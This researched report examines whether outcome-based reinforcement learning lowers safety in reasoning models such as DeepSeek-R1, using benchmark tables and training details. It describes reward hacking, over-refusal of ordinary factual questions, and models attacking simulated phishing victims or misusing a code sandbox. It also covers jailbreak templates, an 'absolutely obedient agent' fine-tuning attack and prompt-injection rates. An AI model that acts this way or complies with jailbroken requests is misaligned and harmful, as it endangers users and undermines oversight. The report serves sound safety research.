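# Safety regressions in reasoning models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning

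## How could training for correct answers change what a model refuses?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, a long stretch of intermediate text, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Much of the training is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the reward depends only on the final result. Usually the reward is also verifiable, which means that a program can compute it, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against a test suite.

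A reward for correct answers does not take safety into account. Yet several evaluations since early 2025 found that reasoning models refuse fewer harmful requests than comparable models without this training, or answer them less safely. Others found no loss, and some found an improvement. It is hard to establish whether the training caused the declines, because the compared models usually differ in several other ways.

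### How a model learns to refuse

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and has not been trained to decline requests. The developer turns it into an instruction-tuned model, usually in two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains it to reproduce example answers, including some refusals of harmful requests. The second trains it to prefer some answers over others, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.

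Refusal examples make up a small share of the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown for Olmo 3, a family of models with an openly published training recipe. The safety dataset CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the roughly 2.1 million examples for SFT, then 2,203 of the 150,000 pairs for DPO. Unsafe answers can still fall sharply after this kind of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. A judge model labelled 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, against 3.0% after the SFT stage of the Instruct version.

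What a model refuses also depends on fairly fine details of how the refusals in its training examples are worded. A typical training refusal has a statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on rationales alone answered substantially more of the harmless requests that look harmful, while their compliance with harmful ones stayed low. This sensitivity is some reason to expect that later training could change what the model refuses.

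By 2023 there was already good evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both already trained to refuse harmful requests, for a single pass on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset with no harmful purpose. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a similar effect. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing several hundred safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to roughly 20%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

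These experiments show that training on harmless material can change what a model refuses. They used SFT and no reinforcement learning, so they cannot settle whether the same happens in reasoning models.

### What the reward adds

SFT pulls a model towards a given text. Reinforcement learning has no target text, only a score for what the model itself wrote. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give the objective in its simplest form:

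$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[f(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the model in training, x a problem from the dataset D, and y the model's output. The function f equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the expected reward. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training, and a larger coefficient β penalizes this movement more strongly.

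The penalty can help preserve refusals by keeping the model close to its starting point, and Cho and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions safety does not change at all. But in a run on mathematics alone, this protection is only indirect. The penalty is averaged over the training problems, so it is never computed on a harmful request and can affect refusals only through the weights that all the model's behaviour shares.

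DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports using 16 answers per question. Suppose that four of the 16 answers to a maths problem match the answer key and receive a reward of 1, while the other twelve receive 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43. Each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go. If all 16 answers had been correct, they would all have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

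The score applies to the whole output, including the chain of thought. Muddled or objectionable reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same score as clear, unobjectionable reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that, in safety training too, a single score for the whole output cannot separate harmful from harmless reasoning steps when the final responses are similar.

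DeepSeek also kept the KL penalty loose. It set the coefficient to 0.001 and, every 400 steps, replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. A model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and DeepSeek wanted to allow this while keeping training stable. As a result, the penalty limits how fast the model drifts much more than how far it eventually drifts.

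### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is the model behind much of the debate, and the order of its training matters for what anyone can conclude from it.

1. DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model of 671 billion parameters.
2. It ran GRPO directly on V3-Base, without any SFT, and obtained R1-Zero. The rewards covered correct results in mathematics, coding and logic, plus a format that separates the reasoning from the answer. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.
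3. It assembled a small set of worked examples, a few thousand in all. The material was R1-Zero's own correct and readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational first-person style, and a language model rewrote more in the same manner. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
4. Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning followed, again with GRPO, and with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
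5. For a second supervised stage, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the model of step 4 and kept only correct ones, about 600,000. It added some 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, translation and factual questions, reusing part of the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek-V3. The training did not continue from step 4: as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, this stage "starts anew" from V3-Base.
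6. A final round of reinforcement learning combined the correctness rewards with two reward models, which are trained networks that grade answers no program can check. One grades helpfulness and looks only at the final answer. The other grades safety and reads the chain of thought as well. DeepSeek trained the safety grader on 106,000 prompts with responses that carried a "safe" or "unsafe" label.

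DeepSeek trained explicitly for safety only in the last 400 of step 6's 1,700 training steps, when it added general instructions and rewards for helpfulness and safety. It kept this period short because it found that longer training on such rewards led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. The prompts for step 6 included 12,000 questions on harmlessness. The V3 data reused in step 5 may also have contained some refusals, but DeepSeek did not report how many in its description of that data.

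DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model most people compare with R1, was trained separately from the same base model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company fine-tuned V3-Base on 1.5 million examples and then applied GRPO, with rule-based rewards where a program could check the answer and a reward model elsewhere. R1 did not go through that process, so comparing it with V3 can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. R1 was less safe than V3 in DeepSeek's own tests without filters, but it may have become less safe during reasoning training, or it may have had less or different safety training in the first place. V3 is also not a clean example of a model without reasoning training, because its mathematics, code and logic examples were generated using an internal R1 model.

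A proper before-and-after test needs checkpoints from one training run. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports safety tests after SFT, after DPO and on the final model, for both a reasoning version (Think) and an ordinary one (Instruct). On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 7.6% for the final Think model, about twice the 3.9% for the final Instruct model. But Think was already at 8.9% after SFT, against 3.0% for Instruct, so the gap existed before reinforcement learning began. They warn that the two versions also differ in training data and objectives, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

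### Three candidate causes

If a model does refuse less after reasoning training, one explanation is forgetting. The reward doesn't score refusals, so the model gradually loses that behaviour as its weights change for other purposes. Qi and colleagues offered this as a possible reason for their results, and it fits the partial recovery they saw when they mixed in safety examples. Forgetting cannot explain R1-Zero's behaviour, because V3-Base had no refusal training to forget. For R1, it could matter only between the model's own training stages.

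Another explanation is that the model becomes more compliant in general. A model gets no reward for declining to answer a maths problem, so over thousands of training steps it learns always to produce an answer. It might then also answer requests it should refuse. Qi and colleagues tested a related effect, though as a deliberate attack. They wrote ten short, harmless conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and does what the user asks. After ten passes of training on these conversations, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst harmfulness score rose from 0% to 87.3%. The tests before and after training used the same system prompt demanding obedience, which the original model had resisted. Training a model to be obedient can evidently make it comply with harmful requests, at least when the training is this direct. Rewarding correct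 answers encourages obedience much less strongly, and it is not yet known whether that is enough to have the same effect.

The remaining candidate is the chain of thought itself. It puts hundreds or thousands of words between the request and the answer, and in that space a model can talk itself into a charitable reading of the request, or start solving it as if it were one more puzzle. If this is the cause, the loss should depend on whether the model reasons at all. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a fairly direct check because users can switch their thinking on and off. Latif and colleagues did so at four sizes and judged only the final answers:

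| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe rate, thinking off | Unsafe rate, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rate went up every time. Since the weights are identical in both columns, forgetting alone cannot explain the difference. But the increases are modest, and they were significant in paired tests only at the three smaller sizes. The switch may also select between two styles of answering that the model learned from different examples, so it may change more than the amount of reasoning.

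Reasoning could plausibly strengthen refusals instead, because a model that thinks before it answers has more opportunity to notice that a request is harmful. Simply asking a model to reason seems to have little effect either way. *Refuse without Refusal* tested adding the cue "Let's think step by step" to each prompt. The changes were small and mixed, and compliance with harmful requests remained low overall. If chains of thought do weaken refusals, the cause is probably how reasoning models have learned to reason, more than the presence of text before the answer.

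The three explanations do not exclude one another, and a single training run could involve all of them.

### How evaluators measure a regression

Studies in this area often report three rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The unsafe rate is the share of its answers that a judge labels harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, whether sent alone or inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals.

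The judge is nearly always another language model, and the choice of judge changes the result. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, comes with its own trained classifier. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that this classifier reaches agreement levels comparable to GPT-4. But DeepSeek, which first scored HarmBench with a smaller model, a version of Llama 2, found that model unreliable and switched to GPT-4o. The scoring threshold also changes the result. Qi and colleagues counted only answers that received the worst of five scores, while Latif and colleagues asked for a safe-or-unsafe label. An unsafe rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to what another would have found on the same model.

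A reasoning model may produce harmful material in its chain of thought and then politely refuse in its final answer. Users of open models can read both. Latif and colleagues therefore report one violation rate for final answers and another for outputs with a violation in either part. They also track how often the model reached a final answer, because an output that stops before then is not a refusal.

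The benchmarks test different things. *HarmBench* (2024) aimed to standardise the testing of attacks and defences, and its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Its requests include standalone harmful ones, on topics such as cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons, and others that come with a realistic context. Some involve copyright, so a model that writes out the lyrics of a protected song fails in the same way as one that explains an attack. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden questions with a grader that considers how specific and convincing an answer is, so a vague and useless reply scores low even when the model did not refuse. DeepSeek describes XSTest as covering eight types of scenario with real safety problems and ten that test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process.

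A lower refusal rate can be an improvement, because over-refusal is a fault. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek put 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects to several models, and GPT-4o classified each response as unsafe, as a refusal, or as safe, meaning a relevant answer with suitable cautions. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe responses to 9.0% of the questions and refused 50.4%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe responses to 10.7% and refused 3.6%. Both sets of figures include the effects of any filters the providers run around their models. By subtraction, Claude answered about 86% of the questions safely and o1 about 41%. If further training moved a model from o1's rates to Claude's, its refusal rate would fall by more than 90% and its unsafe rate would rise by less than two percentage points.

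## What did DeepSeek's own safety report find when it compared R1 with V3?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that contained no safety results. Safety results appeared that September in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version, published in Nature. Appendix D.3 of the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* contains the same material. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added details on safety in response to the reviewers' comments.

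R1 did worse than V3 on DeepSeek's in-house questions and on HarmBench, and far worse when the questions came with a jailbreak. The two models scored about the same on five other public benchmarks and on average across 50 languages.

DeepSeek's hosted service runs both models with an external filter, which the company calls a risk control system. The V3 and R1 figures below are for the models without this filter unless noted. The scores for other companies' models include any filters those companies run.

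### The in-house test

To build its set of 1,120 sensitive questions, DeepSeek wrote 20 in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English. The 28 kinds fall under four headings:

- discrimination;
- illegal behaviour, from gambling to cybercrime and terrorism;
- harmful behaviour, such as self-harm, threats, privacy violations and disclosure of trade secrets;
- ethical problems in families, marriages, schools and workplaces.

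GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or rejected, using specialised prompts for the different kinds of harm. DeepSeek checked a sample of the labels against human judgements and found agreement above 95%.

| Heading (questions) | V3 unsafe | R1 unsafe | V3 rejected | R1 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (320) | 20.3% (65) | 19.7% (63) | 2.5% (8) | 3.8% (12) |
| Illegal behaviour (440) | 17.3% (76) | 28.9% (127) | 13.9% (61) | 8.6% (38) |
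| Harmful behaviour (200) | 17.5% (35) | 32.5% (65) | 9.5% (19) | 6.0% (12) |
| Ethical problems (160) | 13.1% (21) | 16.9% (27) | 1.9% (3) | 0.6% (1) |
| All (1,120) | 17.6% (197) | 25.2% (282) | 8.1% (91) | 5.6% (63) |

DeepSeek reports the percentages. The counts in brackets follow from them, because each kind of harm has 40 questions.

R1 gave 85 more unsafe answers than V3, and 81 of these fall under illegal and harmful behaviour. The two models were almost level on discrimination. The overall gap of 7.6 percentage points on 1,120 questions is probably not due to chance. It is more than four standard errors, or about three if each Chinese question and its translation count as one.

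R1 rejected only 28 fewer questions than V3, so fewer refusals can account for at most a third of the net increase of 85 unsafe answers. The other 57 match a fall in safe answers, meaning those with suitable cautions. Most of the increase therefore comes from questions that V3 answered safely and R1 did not. These are net figures, and some questions may have moved the other way, but DeepSeek did not publish labels for individual questions. The refusal rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so an evaluation that measured nothing else would have missed most of the increase in unsafe answers.

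The labels don't obviously cover an answer that contains nothing dangerous but also offers no caution, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o would rate it safe or unsafe. If R1 adds fewer warnings than V3, some of the 57 could be answers of this kind.

### HarmBench and the other public benchmarks

DeepSeek also used six public benchmarks, on which a higher score means safer answers. V3 scored 67.0 on HarmBench. R1 scored 58.0 when the judge saw only its final answer and 35.0 when the judge saw its reasoning too. If DeepSeek scored the same outputs both ways, roughly 23% of R1's responses passed only when the judge didn't see the reasoning.

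The same issue may affect the in-house result, because DeepSeek does not specify whether GPT-4o read R1's reasoning in that test. If it did, part of the 7.6-point gap could come from reasoning that never reached the final answer. HarmBench provides some evidence that this would not explain the whole gap, since R1 was still nine points below V3 on final answers alone.

DeepSeek attributes the HarmBench result to the benchmark's copyright prompts, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 does not refuse. That is a fair criticism of what the score measures. But V3 faced the same prompts, so they explain the gap only if R1 fails them more often, and DeepSeek gives no scores without them. Other requests very likely contributed, because copyright is only one of the four areas DeepSeek lists for the benchmark and R1 failed 65% of the prompts with its reasoning visible.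 The in-house test supports this, since intellectual property is a small part of it and R1 gave 51 more unsafe answers than V3 under illegal behaviour, a category that does not include intellectual property.

V3 and R1 scored almost the same on the other five benchmarks: Simple Safety Tests (direct requests about topics such as scams and self-harm), BBQ (social bias), a set of attacks collected by Anthropic, XSTest, and Do-Not-Answer (instructions a model should not follow). On final answers, V3 averaged 96.4 across these five and R1 averaged 96.0. R1 scored higher than V3 on Simple Safety Tests, with 98.0 against 95.3.

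One reason may be that several of these benchmarks are too easy to distinguish between current models. Every model in DeepSeek's comparison scored at least 95 on Simple Safety Tests. GPT-4o scored 98.5, yet gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the in-house questions. DeepSeek took four of the five scores from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, in April 2025 and ran Do-Not-Answer itself. It counted any refusal by a filter as safe and gives separate scores without its own filter only for HarmBench. The nearly equal scores on the other five benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe without filters.

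### Jailbreaks

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and randomly combined them with the in-house questions. GPT-4o again labelled the answers, using a prompt DeepSeek had revised to catch manipulation.

| Model | Unsafe, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, direct | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
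| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |

V3 and R1 differ more under jailbreak than anywhere else in DeepSeek's report. Jailbreaking roughly doubled V3's unsafe rate and more than tripled R1's. By subtraction, V3 answered 54.7% of the jailbroken questions safely, and R1 only 12.2%. The judging prompt changed between the direct and jailbreak tests, which makes those two columns slightly less comparable with each other, but this cannot explain the gap between V3 and R1 within the jailbreak column.

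R1 had a low rejection rate, and it was the only model that rejected fewer questions when a jailbreak was present. Every other model rejected more, though V3's increase was very small. Jailbreak templates are often conspicuous, with role-play or instructions to ignore the rules, and a model can learn to treat them as a warning sign. R1 apparently did not learn this, or not well enough to reject more questions.

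o1 is the other reasoning model in the table, and its results look nothing like R1's. Its unsafe rate rose by only 3.1 points, while it rejected almost four in five of the jailbroken questions. It was already cautious without jailbreaks: on direct questions about harmful behaviour it rejected 73.5% and gave unsafe answers to 5.0%, the lowest unsafe rate under that heading. On HarmBench it scored 84.0, the highest of any model without DeepSeek's filter. A reasoning model served to the public can evidently be hard to jailbreak. How much of this comes from o1 itself is unknown, and DeepSeek presumes that OpenAI runs strict filters around it.

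### Fifty languages

DeepSeek then translated its questions into 50 more languages, using the full set for common languages and a sample for rarer ones, for a total of 9,330 questions. A language model did the translation, and people helped correct the results. A safe answer earned 5 points, a rejection 4 and an unsafe answer 0. V3 scored 75.3% of the possible points, R1 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%.

The scoring doesn't explain the apparent conflict with the Chinese and English result, even though a rejection earns nearly as much as a safe answer. Under the same scoring, V3 gets 80.8% and R1 gets 73.7% on the original 1,120 questions, a gap of about seven points. R1 therefore scored about the same in the new languages as in Chinese and English, while V3 scored more than five points lower.

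One possible explanation is that V3's caution was partly specific to Chinese and English, so R1 trailed it by less in other languages. DeepSeek's chart of individual languages is compatible with this. R1 scored lower than V3 in 28 languages, higher in 20 and the same in two. V3 led by a wide margin in Korean (80.2 to 71.6), as did R1 in Somali (67.3 to 50.4) and Tibetan (82.2 to 73.9). The test had fewer than 190 questions per language on average, so most of the smaller differences could be noise.

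### What the filter changes

After each turn of a conversation, the risk control system compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in risky conversations. If a keyword matches, the system sends the message and the model's reply to DeepSeek-V3 with a review prompt. V3 checks the reply against eleven standards, and the system retracts the exchange if the reply breaks any of them.

Some of the standards concern dangerous content such as advice on weapons, drugs or hacking. Others are much broader. They require replies to comply with local policies and laws, and prohibit profanity, lottery predictions and promises to make phone calls on the user's behalf. The prompt also warns the reviewer about jailbreaks and states that a disclaimer does not excuse unsafe content.

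On direct questions the filter reduced R1's unsafe rate from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised its rejection rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. That is about 187 fewer unsafe answers and 243 more rejections. The difference of 56 means that nearly a quarter of the added rejections replaced answers that GPT-4o had considered safe. V3's safe answers fell by a similar amount, about 5% of all questions.

The filter works much better against jailbreaks, removing 95% of R1's unsafe answers to jailbroken questions and about two thirds of those to direct questions. As a result, filtered R1 gave fewer unsafe answers with a jailbreak (4.3%) than without (8.5%). DeepSeek does not explain this, but jailbreak templates probably contain more of the words on the keyword list, so more of these exchanges reach the reviewer. An unsafe answer is not reviewed if the question contains none of those words.

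A very low unsafe rate can hide a large difference between the underlying models. With the filter on, V3 gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of the jailbroken questions and R1 to 4.3%. But V3 answered about half of the questions safely, while R1 answered about 8% safely and the filter blocked nearly all of its other responses.

People who download R1's open weights and run the model themselves get the unfiltered version. Scientific American put R1's downloads from Hugging Face at 10.9 million by the time of the Nature paper. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that DeepSeek advises developers to add comparable safeguards to their own applications. DeepSeek made this easier by printing the whole review prompt, though it only described the keyword list. A developer who copies the design also needs a capable model to do the reviewing, and anyone who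 wants harmful answers can leave the filter out.

### Where DeepSeek's wording and its figures disagree

DeepSeek's commentary sometimes describes the filtered service and sometimes the bare model, often without indicating which. The clearest case is its statement that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour and ethical problems, which is accurate for DeepSeek's own service but badly misleading for someone who plans to run the weights. Bare R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions on illegal behaviour, the worst result of any model in that category, and only GPT-4o did worse on ethical problems. With the filter, R1's unsafe rates fell to 6.6% on illegal behaviour and 6.9% on ethical problems, and only filtered V3 did better in either category.

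The remarks on jailbreaks have similar problems. DeepSeek writes that all the tested models gave more unsafe answers and more rejections under attack, but R1's rejections fell from 5.6% to 1.9%, and the unsafe rates of both filtered models also fell. DeepSeek also concludes that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks than closed ones because people who run them locally have no filter. That fits R1 and V3, but Qwen2.5, an open model, had a slightly lower unsafe rate under jailbreaks than GPT-4o, a closed one (29.7% against 30.4%).

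In the main text, DeepSeek calls R1's own level of safety "moderate". The multilingual results support that description, since R1 scored within about a point of GPT-4o. The description is harder to defend for the jailbreak test, where R1's unsafe rate was more than twice that of the next-worst model. Readers who take "moderate" as a summary of the whole appendix would overestimate the safety of the open weights.

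DeepSeek published the unfavourable numbers next to the favourable ones, so nothing here suggests that it hid the regression, though the report's tables are a better guide than its commentary. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* independently found evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

### Did safety training make R1 refuse more?

The first version of the paper had no safety results, but it made one remark about refusals. R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, and V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score mainly to a tendency to refuse certain questions after reinforcement learning for safety, and claimed that R1 could exceed 70% without that training. The benchmark measures how accurately models answer short factual questions in Chinese, rather than how safe they are (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Chinese SimpleQA*).

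The revised paper omits the remark, but its scores for R1's successive training stages allow a partial check of it. The model's score fell from 66.9% to 63.7% during the final round of reinforcement learning, the only round that trained explicitly for safety. So about three of the four points between R1 and V3 appeared in the round that DeepSeek blamed.

The claim about exceeding 70% has less support. R1-Zero, which had no safety training, scored 66.4%, and the model before the final round did not reach 70% either. DeepSeek may have meant a separate run of the final round without the safety rewards, but it published no such result. The scores also count only correct answers, so they don't distinguish refusals from mistakes, and the final round rewarded helpfulness and reasoning as well as safety. Refusals are a plausible cause of the drop, and DeepSeek could presumably see them in the model's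 answers, but the cause can't be confirmed from the published figures.

If DeepSeek was right, safety training taught R1 to decline some ordinary factual questions, yet the finished model rejected fewer of the in-house safety questions than V3 did. DeepSeek did not identify the factual questions, so it is hard to know what R1 learned to avoid.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* presents a published commentary that criticizes the Nature paper for, among other things, its limited safety evaluations. The most important limit for explaining R1's losses is that DeepSeek ran its safety comparison only on the finished model. It also had R1-Zero and three intermediate versions of R1, and it published coding scores for all of them. If it had tested each one on the same 1,120 questions, readers could see whether unsafe answers increased during the reinforcement learning on reasoning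 problems and whether the final round reduced them.

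## What did independent evaluators find for DeepSeek's models, and why do they disagree?

At least five groups outside DeepSeek have compared its reasoning models with V3 or with a later non-reasoning version. On direct harmful requests in English, R1 was less safe than V3 in most of their tests, sometimes by a wide margin, but safer in the largest one. Three of the four groups that tried jailbreaks found the reasoning models safer, which contradicts DeepSeek's own result. Several widely quoted tests of R1 did not include V3, so they can't show whether reasoning training made a difference.

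### Direct requests in English

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports the simplest comparison. The researchers, mostly at Mila and McGill University, sent 200 HarmBench requests to both models and used Llama-Guard, a Meta safety classifier, to label the answers.

| Category (requests) | V3 harmful | R1 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs (28) | 3.6% (1) | 46.4% (13) |
| Cybercrime (40) | 35.0% (14) | 42.5% (17) |
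| Harassment (19) | 5.3% (1) | 5.3% (1) |
| Illegal activity (58) | 3.4% (2) | 12.1% (7) |
| Misinformation (34) | 50.0% (17) | 58.8% (20) |
| General harm (21) | 4.8% (1) | 9.5% (2) |
| All (200) | 18.0% (36) | 30.0% (60) |

The paper gives only the percentages. The counts in brackets are whole numbers that reproduce them and add up to 200.

R1 gave 24 more harmful answers than V3, and 12 of these concerned chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Across the other five categories, R1's rate was 27.3% and V3's was 20.3%, a difference that could be due to chance with 172 requests. The test therefore gives good evidence that R1 is less safe than V3 on chemical and biological weapons or drugs, but only weak evidence of a broader decline. DeepSeek attributed R1's result in its own HarmBench test to the model not refusing copyright prompts, but R1 also did worse than V3 on these 200 requests,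 which included no copyright prompts.

Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, found a much larger gap. They wrote 3,100 questions, in Chinese and English versions, to cover the risks listed in a Chinese security standard for generative AI services. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers, and people checked samples. The team did not score one of the standard's five categories, the reliability of specialised services, because judging it takes expert knowledge. The unsafe rates for the other four were:

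| Risk category | V3, English | R1, English | V3, Chinese | R1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial misconduct | 11.2% | 69.0% | 12.4% | 28.0% |
| Infringement of rights | 9.4% | 66.1% | 6.1% | 19.7% |
| Violation of core socialist values | 9.9% | 59.5% | 4.5% | 14.8% |
| Discrimination | 21.1% | 54.3% | 14.1% | 27.3% |
| Average of the four | 12.9% | 62.2% | 9.3% | 22.5% |

In English, R1's average unsafe rate was almost five times V3's. Ying and colleagues attribute this to R1's exposed chain of thought, but comparing R1 with V3 can't establish that this is the cause.

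*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the widest set of tests, with GPT-4o as the main judge. It reports safety rates, so higher numbers are better here. It also includes OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for comparison.

| Benchmark (cases) | V3 safe | R1 safe | o3-mini safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, many kinds of risk (5,694) | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
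| MITRE, help with cyberattacks (377) | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Code interpreter abuse (500) | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Spear phishing (200) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

AIR-Bench covers 314 kinds of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies. R1 gave about 730 more safe answers than V3, far too many to attribute to chance. R1 also fully answered 96.0% of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 98.0% for V3, so its better AIR-Bench score did not come from refusing everything that looked suspicious.

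By contrast, R1 was less safe than V3 on two of the cybersecurity tests. The MITRE test consists of requests for help with 377 known attack techniques, and R1 responded safely to about 28 of them, compared with 55 for V3. The code interpreter test checks whether a model that can run code will use it maliciously, such as by breaking out of its sandbox. R1's safety rate was 32.6 points below V3's on this test, and more than 50 points below on the social engineering part. In the phishing test, the model has to deceive a simulated victim over several messages. V3 and R1 attacked in every conversation, while o3-mini attacked in 5%.

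Zhou and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the input to override the model's task. The attacks succeeded in 40.2% of 251 cases against R1 and 34.3% against V3. Zhou and colleagues write that reasoning models were nearly twice as vulnerable to direct injections. This is true of the distilled R1 compared with the Llama model it was based on, but the gap between R1 and V3 was smaller, with direct injections succeeding 34.7% and 26.5% of the time.

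These studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of requests. R1 did especially badly on requests involving chemistry, hacking and running code, technical tasks fairly close to the ones its training rewarded. AIR-Bench's questions cover hundreds of policy topics, and on one of them, discrimination, DeepSeek's own test also found R1 about level with V3. But Ying and colleagues found R1 far worse on English prompts about discrimination, so the kind of request can't be the whole explanation.

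V3's unsafe rate also varies more between tests than R1's. On AIR-Bench, the rate was 61.2% for V3 and 48.4% for R1. On the English questions of Ying and colleagues, it was 12.9% for V3 and 62.2% for R1. The tests use different judging criteria, but V3's caution may also depend heavily on how a request is worded. If so, which model looks safer depends largely on the benchmark.

### Later versions on direct requests

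DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, compared the March update, V3-0324, with the May update, R1-0528, and found almost no gap on direct requests. It also covered V3.1, a later model whose thinking users can switch on or off.

The team had language models write new requests based on HarmBench examples, then edited and filtered them by hand, leaving 20 in each of the six categories that *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* used. The grading followed the StrongREJECT rubric. The results table lists "success scores", where success means the request obtained harmful help, so a lower score is safer.

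V3-0324 scored 30.8% and R1-0528 scored 30.0%. V3.1 scored 28.3% with thinking off and 26.7% with thinking on. Every category score is a multiple of 5%, so the team apparently counted each of the 20 requests in each category as a full success or a failure. In that case, R1-0528 and V3-0324 differ by one request out of 120, and the two modes of V3.1 differ by two. With a sample this small, the true gap could be as large as about ten points in either direction.

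The requests can detect a large safety loss. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 12.5% with thinking off and 30.0% with thinking on. In the July 2025 update, the non-thinking and thinking versions scored almost the same, at 10.0% and 9.2%. So the loss in the first Qwen3-235B is not an unavoidable result of training a model to reason.

The gap between R1 and V3 may have closed because the March update made V3 less cautious, rather than because R1 became safer. On requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reported rates of 46.4% for R1 and 3.6% for V3. The *FlagEval Findings Report* reported 40.0% for R1-0528 and 45.0% for V3. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two reports used different requests and grading, and each figure rests on fewer than 30 requests.

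V3.1 had just replaced the two older models on DeepSeek's own service, so the FlagEval team accessed the DeepSeek models partly through that service and partly through outside providers. If only some of these routes had a safety filter, the comparison could be skewed.

### Chinese-language tests

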